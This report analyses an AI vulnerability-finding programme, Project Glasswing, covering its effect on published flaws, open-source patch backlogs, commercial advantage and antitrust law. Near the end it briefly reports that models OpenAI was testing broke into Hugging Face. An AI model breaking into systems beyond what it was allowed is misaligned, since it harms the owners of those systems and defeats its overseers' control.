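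The timing of CVE entries suggests that members were finding new flaws rather than clearing out old reports. A vendor reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the entry later. The median wait between the two fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not increase. This evidence is weaker for flaws a vendor finds itself, because the vendor may reserve the number only once the fix is ready.

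The average member firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws per month before access and 32 per month afterwards. Mosk treats this eightfold rise as the most direct evidence that the model led to new discoveries inside the firms. But flaws credited to outsiders also rose, from 18 a month to 54, and those with no named finder rose from 7 to 30. Staff account for about a third of the total rise and outsiders for about two fifths. Some of these outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another member, but most probably had no access to Mythos Preview, so the headline doubling probably includes flaws that members did not find with the model.

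The published record shows no slowdown in fixing flaws. The Zero Day Initiative is a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors. For flaws it had reported to members, Mosk's best estimate is that the time to a fix fell by about 28% relative to other vendors, though the change is not statistically significant. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams did not have the model, kept passing on members' fixes in a median of one day.

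### Attackers used a smaller share but not fewer flaws

Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, and many users install fixes slowly, so doubling the number of published flaws could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of members' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in flaws already under attack on the day of publication.

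However, Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing members with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Members had about 6.5 such flaws a month both before and after the launch. The share of flaws that were exploited fell because members published more flaws in total. For example, if members publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%. If members publish 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share is 0.6%. This drop of 0.8 percentage points is nearly as large as the one Mosk measured.

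The extra flaws were therefore ones that attackers were not using, and announcing them did not start a wave of attacks within three months. But they were not obviously harmless, because a standard forecasting system rated them just as likely to be exploited as earlier flaws, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures.

Attacks are too rare for a precise estimate. Mosk estimates that exploitation within three months of publication fell by about a third, but his margin of error runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. He calls the falling share suggestive but not established. He also points out that before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. Any benefit from finding flaws first should therefore appear later.

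### Outside researchers moved to other code

Independent researchers now had to compete with in-house teams that had Mythos Preview. Mosk followed the 7,237 outside people and teams credited with finding a flaw in 2024 to see how they responded. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than those who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and were no more likely to stop publishing.

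For most people the change was small. Among the 981 researchers with more than half of their 2024 work on members' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw per person in that code every two years. Mosk has not yet measured the effect on their income, which depends on the bounties vendors pay. Part of the fall may also be unrelated to Mythos Preview, because these researchers' output on members' code was already drifting down in 2025, as one would expect of people selected for a productive 2024.

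The 57% is a relative figure, and outsiders' reports about members' code roughly tripled overall. Reports from people with no credit in 2024 quadrupled, while reports involving researchers with a 2024 credit doubled. Members' usual specialists therefore accounted for a smaller share of reports as many newcomers arrived, presumably with help from public AI models, though Mosk does not test that. Vendors outside the programme benefited as specialists moved to checking their code.

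### How far to trust the estimate

The size of the effect depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Estimated rise in members' published flaws |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | About 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for members' access to Claude Opus 4.6 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | About 40% |

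Anthropic chose large American companies with strong security teams as members. These companies would probably have adopted any good new tool faster than a maker of cheap routers, which pushes the main estimate up. They could also buy Claude Opus 4.6, on general sale from February 2026, while Chinese firms could not. Adjusting for access to Opus 4.6 cuts the estimated effect of Mythos Preview to about 63%. This adjustment may be too large, because the period credited to Opus 4.6 includes March, when launch partners already had Mythos Preview.

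Comparing members with large non-Chinese firms deals with much of this problem, because those firms could buy the same public models. The estimate of 40% is only weakly significant, with a margin of error that runs from a small fall to a doubling. But two features of the comparison lower the estimate. First, it covers only April and May, when the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller than it was later. Second, it includes firms that already had the model. Mosk lists Cloudflare among the firms without access, but Anthropic counted it as a partner in May. Others on his list could be among the 40 or more organisations that Anthropic admitted in April without naming them.

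The 40% comparison stops before the June expansion, after which Mosk could not be sure which firms had access. Oracle's count then reached more than 700 a month, higher than any launch partner's. This surge fits his account if Oracle had Mythos by then, but otherwise it suggests that a company could get a similar result with other tools.

Wider data are similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations, including launch partners such as Microsoft and Google and organisations that were not launch partners, such as Oracle, Samsung and SAP. Together they published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Their monthly high before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI cautioned that some of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws.

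Chinese law could also distort the comparison. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and has barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Difference-in-differences removes most of the effect of rules that stay the same, because they affect how much Chinese firms publish but not how fast that number grows. A tightening after April would have held Chinese counts down and made the members' rise look too large. Mosk checked for one and found that published flaws in Chinese products instead rose from 157 a month to 193, and that more independent researchers received credit for them. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

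Outsiders find most of the published flaws in Chinese firms' products. VulDB, an independent registry, issued 44% of these firms' CVE numbers on behalf of researchers, and the records credit almost none of the flaws to the firms' own staff. The Chinese figures therefore show little about what the firms found with their own AI tools. If the firms found many flaws and fixed them without publishing them, the true gap in discovery is smaller than the estimate.

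The study counts only published flaws, so it misses most of what members like Cloudflare and JPMorganChase gained. Companies rarely request CVE numbers for flaws in their private code. Cloudflare told Anthropic that it had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious, yet it published about one CVE a month. JPMorganChase published none in almost three years.

Vendors normally publish a flaw only when they have a fix. A flaw that a member found in April and had still not fixed in October would not appear in the data. The study therefore understates how many flaws members found, and it may overstate how quickly they fixed them because the slowest cases are missing.

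The number of member firms is also small. Mosk calculated the uncertainty in twelve ways, one of which gave a range that includes zero. An effect of 40% to 120% on published flaws seems a fair reading of the study. The effect on flaws found was probably larger.

### What members found but did not publish

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, and that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month, of every severity, across the 13 firms it covers. Most of the serious flaws that members found in the first weeks were therefore still unpublished.

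Two partners gave results that outsiders can interpret more easily. Cloudflare's security team considered Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla's result is the best evidence that the model itself made a difference, because the same organisation searched much the same code with two models a short time apart. The result does not show how much Mozilla spent on each search, and a bigger budget for the older model would have narrowed the gap. Epoch AI also noted that Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said the model had found no new class of flaw.

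Anthropic's October count was at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities at members. That is more than the 93,450 flaws the whole CVE system had published in 2026 by early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500. Help Net Security reported that more than 33,000 of the flaws were rated critical or high.

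The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of 33 organisations, and outsiders cannot check it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported that the organisations classified their findings differently. CNA reported that Anthropic expected the true figure to be at least five times higher. Scaling up from 33 organisations to about 200 gives a similar result, but this assumes that those that did not answer found nearly as much.

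The number of fixes is a better guide to security. According to Punto Informatico, organisations had released more than 9,300 patches by October, about one for every 14 flaws in the combined total. The share of flaws fixed could be much higher, because one patch can close several flaws and members may not have reported all their patches. Even so, members had probably found far more flaws than they had fixed.

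### The queue in open-source projects

Much of the world's software depends on open-source code that volunteers maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reported some of what it found to their maintainers. Outside security firms checked some of the reports first, but Anthropic sent most of them without outside review. Anthropic publishes the totals, so this is the only part of the programme where outsiders can follow flaws from discovery to repair.

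By 22 May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them critical or high. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had rated them, or nearly so. One flaw, in the wolfSSL encryption library, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine and make a fake bank site look real.

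Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, carried the first totals from Anthropic's public dashboard in May. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. But between the two dates maintainers received about 650 new reports a month and patched about 100, so the number of reported flaws still unpatched grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

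VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gave an even bleaker account on 9 November. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. That was only 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total over the same period. Of the other flaws on the list, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

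The 217 and the dashboard's 629 probably count different things. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the larger figure includes every flaw patched after it was reported. The ledger withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, so it may list many patched flaws only as reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that checked VulnCheck's review against the dashboard, concluded that some of the criticism was valid and some was based on a misreading. By either count, maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws.

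Garrity also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a second entry for one of its own findings, and counts flaws that others already knew about among those it withdrew. Garrity had better evidence for the same concern in his September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), where he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

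Garrity had a stronger case for doubting Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. The figure includes flaws that were already known and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it measures how often the model found a genuine fault rather than one worth a volunteer's time. In September, among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%.

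Curl's maintainers had a much lower opinion of the reports they received. By early November they had assessed 25 of Anthropic's 34 published reports, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and accepting six, all of low severity. Curl is an extreme case because so many people had already searched it, and these reports came through OSS Scanner. Anthropic launched that service in October because its own reviewers could not keep up. It speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

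### Why some fixes are quick and others slow

Mosk found no slowdown in fixes at large vendors, while Anthropic's dashboard shows thousands of flaws waiting to be fixed. Both can be right, because Mosk timed the fixes that vendors completed and the dashboard shows how many reports have led to a fix.

In May, Anthropic said that open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average leaves out flaws that haven't been patched, so it can be short even when most flaws remain. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic usually allows 90 days before publishing details. It had probably also missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

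Large vendors are also better placed to fix flaws because their own engineers can check a finding, change the code and schedule the release. Anthropic reported that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security and the public model Opus 4.7. It attributed the difference from open source to companies fixing their own code. An open-source volunteer has to understand a stranger's report, decide whether it matters, write a patch and agree on a publication date, often after a day's work at another job.

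Linux distributions can pass on a fix in a day because somebody else has already written it. Their speed is good evidence that distributing fixes still works, but little evidence of how the maintainers at the start of the process are doing.

Vendors and volunteers probably differ only in degree. Members reported far more flaws than patches, and Mosk concluded that fixing flaws may now be the limiting step for them too. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" through Project Glasswing.

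### What came from being early

Members received a better model, money to run it, and several weeks or months with it before others could buy anything similar. Mosk measured the combined effect of all three, because no company in his data got one without the others.

The quality of the findings came from the model. Cloudflare would presumably have had its low rate of false alarms, and Mozilla its tenfold rise, whenever they got access, even if everyone else had got it on the same day. The same is probably true of the bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The number of findings also depended on Anthropic's credits. Nobody has measured how many of the same flaws an older public model would have found on the same budget.

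Early access mattered for the flaws that members fixed before attackers had a comparable tool. The main estimate implies roughly 1,400 extra published flaws at the 13 firms from April to June, before there was an open-weight model that could sometimes take over a simulated company network. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms implies roughly 500. Members also fixed flaws that never received a CVE number, so the real gain was larger. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, members could have found the same flaws, but attackers would have been searching for them too.

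Members gained nothing from finding flaws early if they left them unfixed. Those flaws were still open when other models caught up, and each member also had a list of them that a thief could use. Most open-source maintainers were in a similar position, except that Anthropic, rather than the maintainers, held many of the findings until it had time to check and report them.

Keeping the model from independent researchers and other companies made members safer only to the extent that it also kept the model from attackers. One drawback was that specialists in members' code had to compete without the tool.

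There is no evidence so far that attacks on members' products have fallen, which would be the best sign that early access worked. Attackers already knew of four flaws a month in members' products when vendors published them, and that number had not fallen significantly for flaws published by the end of May 2026.

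## Commercial advantage, outsiders and competition law

Membership can benefit a company commercially even if attacks on its products never decrease. Its staff learn to use a model before competitors can buy it, some members sell services that depend on the model, and any member can advertise that a developer chose it. There is less evidence of these gains than of vulnerabilities, because companies publish flaws but rarely disclose what they earn from a particular service.

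### Learning the model before rivals

How long members' lead lasted depended on what a competitor wanted to buy. A company that wanted a strong general-purpose model waited nine weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, until Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale. Anthropic limited members' use of Mythos Preview to defensive security work, so they had little right to exploit those weeks commercially. A company that wanted Mythos with its cyber safeguards lifted waited 26 weeks, until applications opened in October, unless Anthropic selected the company sooner. From early May, some of these companies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber instead.

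Practice with the model may have helped members more than the dates suggest. A security team that receives thousands of findings has to learn which ones to trust and how to get them to the right engineers, and a competitor that buys the model later starts that work from the beginning. Mosk's figures are consistent with such learning, because the number of members' published flaws rose much more in the summer than in the first two months. But members also received a newer model in June, and flaws found in spring took weeks to fix and publish, so his data can't separate the effect of learning from these other possible causes.

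His comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms comes closest to measuring a lead over competitors, but its estimate of about 40% is so imprecise that the true gain could be zero. Counting published flaws also doesn't measure revenue, and some customers may see a long list of flaws as a bad sign.

### Selling work built on restricted models

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were the two specialist security vendors among the launch partners, so they had the most obvious chance to sell something new. The programmes' rules on resale and client work limit what they and other vendors can sell.

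A consultancy can't rent out its login, but it can sell the finished report. If a hospital wants to authorize a test attack on its patient portal, an approved firm can do the work with a model that the hospital itself could not use in that way. Approval gives a firm a commercial advantage for as long as its competitors lack it. Anthropic asks small testing firms for a business registration at least a year old, so a new firm may have to compete without the model for its first year, even if its founders are excellent testers.

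How much members earn this way is unclear. Most probably gained late, because Project Glasswing began as a scheme for members to fix critical software, and the published rules on client work date from the autumn.

### What an announcement signals

Anthropic let most of the organisations it admitted in June decide whether to disclose their membership. BT and SK Telecom did so within a week, while Samsung and SK hynix did not at first confirm press reports that they had joined.

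Customers can learn something from a company's membership only if an ordinary company could not obtain it. In June, membership meant that Anthropic believed a successful attack on the company's code could be catastrophic, and that the company had met Anthropic's security requirements. That is useful for a telecoms operator to tell regulators and large customers. Membership is better evidence of the company's importance than of its skill, and it does not show how many flaws the company went on to fix.

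The signal has weakened since October, because an individual can now apply for the lowest access tier with a photo ID. In November, Data Ingenious announced that it had Mythos 5.2 but didn't name its tier. Its customers learned much less from this than BT's customers did from an announcement in June that may sound similar.

Companies clearly expected to gain from membership. The board of one Asian bank, for example, demanded to know how the bank could get into Project Glasswing. But that doesn't mean membership increased sales, and customers may have paid no attention to any of these announcements.

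### What share prices could and could not show

If investors thought membership valuable, members' shares should have risen when they heard about it. Economists test such claims with an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved on an ordinary day and subtracts that from what it did:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the whole market's. The constants α and β come from earlier data and describe how the share usually moves when the market does.

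The method works badly for the April launch because investors learned at the same time which companies were members and that a model could find serious flaws in widely used software. The news about the model affected members and non-members alike. It could have hurt security vendors if investors feared that AI would replace their products, or helped them if investors expected customers to spend more on defence. Comparing CrowdStrike with a similar vendor outside the programme would remove some of this common effect. The remaining difference would still partly reflect whatever led Anthropic to choose CrowdStrike, and two specialist vendors are a very small sample.

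The gains of very large members would also be hard to detect in share prices. If a launch partner worth $3 trillion gained $1 billion from membership, its shares would rise by about 0.03%, far less than they move on an ordinary day.

Later announcements are easier to interpret, but other news and investments still complicate them. BT confirmed its membership one day before Anthropic released Fable 5. SK Telecom owned a large stake in Anthropic, so good news about Anthropic would have lifted its shares whether or not it was a member. Such stakes can be worth far more than membership. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's first-quarter earnings, and that quarter ended a week before the launch. A rise in a member's shares would therefore be weak evidence that investors valued membership.

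### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. The rivals then charge more or sell less, so the firm can raise its own price or take their customers. It doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive them out of business. The strategy is profitable if the price the firm can get for what it already sells rises by more than its own average cost. One way to raise rivals' costs is to keep them from buying something they need.

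Suppose a hospital invites two firms to bid for a test of its patient portal, one a member of an access programme and the other a small firm outside it. Without the restricted model, either firm would need 400 hours at $150 an hour, or $60,000. With it, the member needs 250 hours and $2,500 of model use, or $40,000. The firms underbid each other until the outsider drops out, so the member wins at just under $60,000. All the numbers are invented.

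| Who has the restricted model | Member's cost | Small firm's cost | Hospital pays about | Winner's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | None; either may win |
| Only the member | $40,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Only the member, but the small firm has a weaker substitute | $40,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| Both firms | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | None; either may win |

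When only the member gets the model, the hospital's price does not change, yet the small firm goes from winning about half of such contracts to winning none. The hospital would have paid $20,000 less if both firms had the model, but it can't see that loss. The hospital's loss matters more in court, because American judges often say that antitrust law protects competition, not competitors. A small firm that complained only of its own lost contracts would probably fail.

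The theory fits access programmes imperfectly. The restriction stopped the small firm's costs from falling below $60,000 but did not raise them. They would rise only if clients began to demand testing so thorough that the firm could match it only by working more hours. In Salop and Scheffman's account, the firm that benefits also arranges the exclusion. But Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing and quadrupled their number within two months, which a member that had paid for exclusivity would have had reason to resist. There is no public evidence that any member asked for or bought the exclusion of others.

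In April, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Google could secure its browser while competitors outside the group could not, so their products might be more exposed once the model became public. She made the same point about CrowdStrike and smaller security firms. Browsers turned out to be a poor example, because Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, also had Mythos Preview. Her example of small security firms has held up better.

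### How far the replies go

Defenders of restricted access reply that the fixes reach everybody. When a member repairs a flaw in Linux, the small firm's own servers become safer too. This improves the firm's security but not its competitive position, since it still bids $60,000 for the hospital's contract. Members' fixes also don't secure a competing product that runs on a company's own private code, because nobody outside the company can search that code and patching a member's product doesn't patch it.

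Access also widened within months, so most of the disadvantage was temporary. Some of it can outlast the restriction, because a client who is happy with a firm's work has little reason to hold another tender six months later.

Using a public model is the best response for some outside firms but does not help others. A firm that reviews code could use one as the weaker substitute in the table, which cuts the member's margin by three quarters. A firm whose clients want proof that an attacker could get in needs an upper access tier, because Anthropic's public version does not build exploits. OpenAI's larger programme gave many firms another substitute.

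The commercial harm was probably real but short-lived for American firms that could get approval from either developer. It lasted longer for Indian software companies, which were still negotiating for access in the summer. Chinese companies and most individual testers remain shut out. The independent researchers who moved away from members' code also suffered harm that no patch made up for.

### One supplier or a group of rivals

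Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone does not violate it. In its 1919 Colgate decision, the Supreme Court held that a supplier not seeking a monopoly may generally choose its customers and announce its terms in advance. But if rivals agree to fix prices or divide up customers, courts condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits.

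For most other agreements, American courts apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendant can then justify the agreement by showing that it benefits competition, for example through a better product. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

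Singh argued that Project Glasswing "clearly constitutes a concerted action" and might be a concerted refusal to deal, in which competitors jointly shut somebody out. Courts sometimes treat such boycotts as automatically illegal. Her argument depends on whether members agreed with one another to keep others out, or each only accepted Anthropic's terms. Toys "R" Us lost a case on this question after it persuaded leading toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouses, each on the understanding that the others would too. Nothing public suggests that Apple joined Project Glasswing on condition that Anthropic refuse somebody else.

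An agreement between a supplier and a customer still falls under Section 1, but courts judge it by the rule of reason. Project Glasswing's critics would struggle with the first step of that test, showing serious harm, because OpenAI had a model of similar strength within weeks and was admitting far more people. They would do better at the last step, showing that a less restrictive arrangement was possible, because OpenAI's intake is the best evidence of one. Anthropic could answer that the models OpenAI opened to those thousands of people were worse at building exploits.

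The strongest facts in Singh's favour are that Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in AI and with each other in many other areas, and that members promised to share what they learned. She noted that the US Justice Department believes exchanging information can break the law even if no price-fixing follows. She proposed that the companies ask the department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a company's planned conduct. The letter doesn't prevent a later case, but it makes one less likely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued such letters for medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate.

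An industry body starts in a weaker legal position than an access programme because any agreement among its members is an agreement among rivals. The risk then depends on what they discuss. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, describes exchanging information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques as safer. Discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development is riskier because developers compete on these. The Frontier Model Forum's published agreement, with its nine safety and security uses, stays mostly within the safer topics.

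Safety does not automatically excuse an agreement to compete less. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would produce cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that the rule of reason does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. A forum of AI developers could agree on how to measure a jailbreak with some confidence that this was lawful, but an agreement that nobody would release a model until all members were ready would be close to the engineers' ban.

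For two years, companies have had no official guidance on where the legal line falls. Under the previous guidelines, from 2000, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose participants held no more than 20% of the affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The Frontier Model Forum's six members include most of America's leading developers, so they would have been far above that limit. The guidelines did not give companies immunity in any case, as the International Center for Law & Economics pointed out.

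The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Department of Justice's release, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, listed information sharing and "conditional dealing with competitors" among the possible subjects. There was still no replacement in July, according to aicentral. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated delay in releasing new capabilities counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

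### Research ventures and shared threat information

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of some cooperation. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing also limit a successful plaintiff's recovery to its actual losses, instead of the usual three times those losses. The notice must name the partners and describe the venture's aims, and the government publishes it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants the agencies to go further and presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they are reasonably limited to work such as research and testing.

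The statute gives little protection to an access programme, whose members buy a service and search their own code. A joint project between Anthropic and some partners to build a better scanner could qualify. The statute is better suited to the Frontier Model Forum, which organises research among competitors and could register a defined project, such as a shared test of whether models give dangerous biology answers. The protection excludes exchanges about prices, sales and marketing that the research does not need. Since 2004 the statute has also covered organisations that write standards through an open, balanced process with a right of appeal. INCITS, the accredited committee working on a frontier AI standard, fits that description much better than the Forum, whose board is made up only of members.

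The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection. Under it, private companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for security purposes, and a software vulnerability counts as such an indicator. Project Glasswing's members can therefore tell one another about flaws with little antitrust risk. The act does not protect boycotts or exchanges of plans about future competition, and it does not address whom a group excludes.

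The act only partly protects an industry body. A jailbreak that helps someone hack a network fits the act's purpose, but one that produces instructions for growing a virus probably does not, because it does not threaten a computer system. Whether the act covers distillation is also doubtful. This is one reason the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clarity.

The act is in force on 5 December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported, before a stopgap funding law extended it. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, but in early November the Senate had not begun to debate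 its own version. Industry associations told House leaders that the administration considers Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, "fundamentally at risk" without the act.

If the act lapses again, companies will have to rely on a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC wrote that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement describes how the two agencies intend to use their discretion. A court may find it persuasive, but it does not stop a private company or a state from suing.

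### The European rules

European Union law makes a similar distinction in two articles of its founding treaty. Article 101 prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by associations of companies, that restrict competition. An agreement is exempt if it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Article 102 prohibits a company that dominates a market from abusing its position.

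The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies in the sense of Article 101, which can apply to American firms whose agreements affect European markets. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain fairly clearly how the Forum can write standards lawfully. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use it on fair terms. The Forum's jailbreak scale meets most of these conditions. Outsiders can comment on it and use it, but they have no vote on the final text.

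A European company that Anthropic turned away would look first to Article 102, which would require it to show that Anthropic was dominant. That would be difficult because OpenAI and Google sell competing models. Even a dominant firm has considerable freedom to refuse customers. In the Bronner case of 1998, a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if the service is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, and there is no objective justification. An excluded security firm could buy a competing tool, and the danger of misuse gives a developer an objective justification for vetting its customers.

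The argument would be stronger if one developer held a long lead in a skill essential to security firms. A small firm could lose its clients after five or six months without a substitute. In 2026 the closest competitor caught up on most tests within weeks or months, which weakened any such claim.

### The FTC, the "moat" and the slowdown suit

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Axios reported. It also plans to make executives testify.

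The FTC inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, not competition, so it does not examine whether Anthropic or OpenAI chose members fairly. It could still cover the access programmes if a developer misled customers about its safeguards. The FTC's earlier work on competition included a 2024 study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). All three cloud companies are launch partners in Project Glasswing and members of the Frontier Model Forum, where each sits on the board with a developer in which it has invested.

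FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave his warning about moats on 15 September at Georgetown University. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down and for the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. He said companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

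The Federal Trade Commission chairman was objecting to the combination of new rules and permission to coordinate, not to access programmes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he thought a month earlier that competition among model developers, the market in which those programmes operate, looked healthy and that the larger dangers lay in chips, power and construction.

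Some of the developers' rivals shared his suspicion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety and said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Former officials from the previous administration agreed that the law did not require one, including Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division and said that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

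If that is right, developers need an exemption only for an agreement on pace, which goes beyond safety research. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Such an exemption would make access programmes more valuable to their members, because members gain more from early access when every developer has agreed to delay public release.

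Four subscribers to AI services had already sued over the idea in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they said would make paid subscriptions worth less. Their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", reported in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

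*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and other chief executives' expressions of support. These statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because competitors can publicly approve of the same idea and still decide separately. The suit does not challenge Project Glasswing, Daybreak or the Frontier Model Forum.

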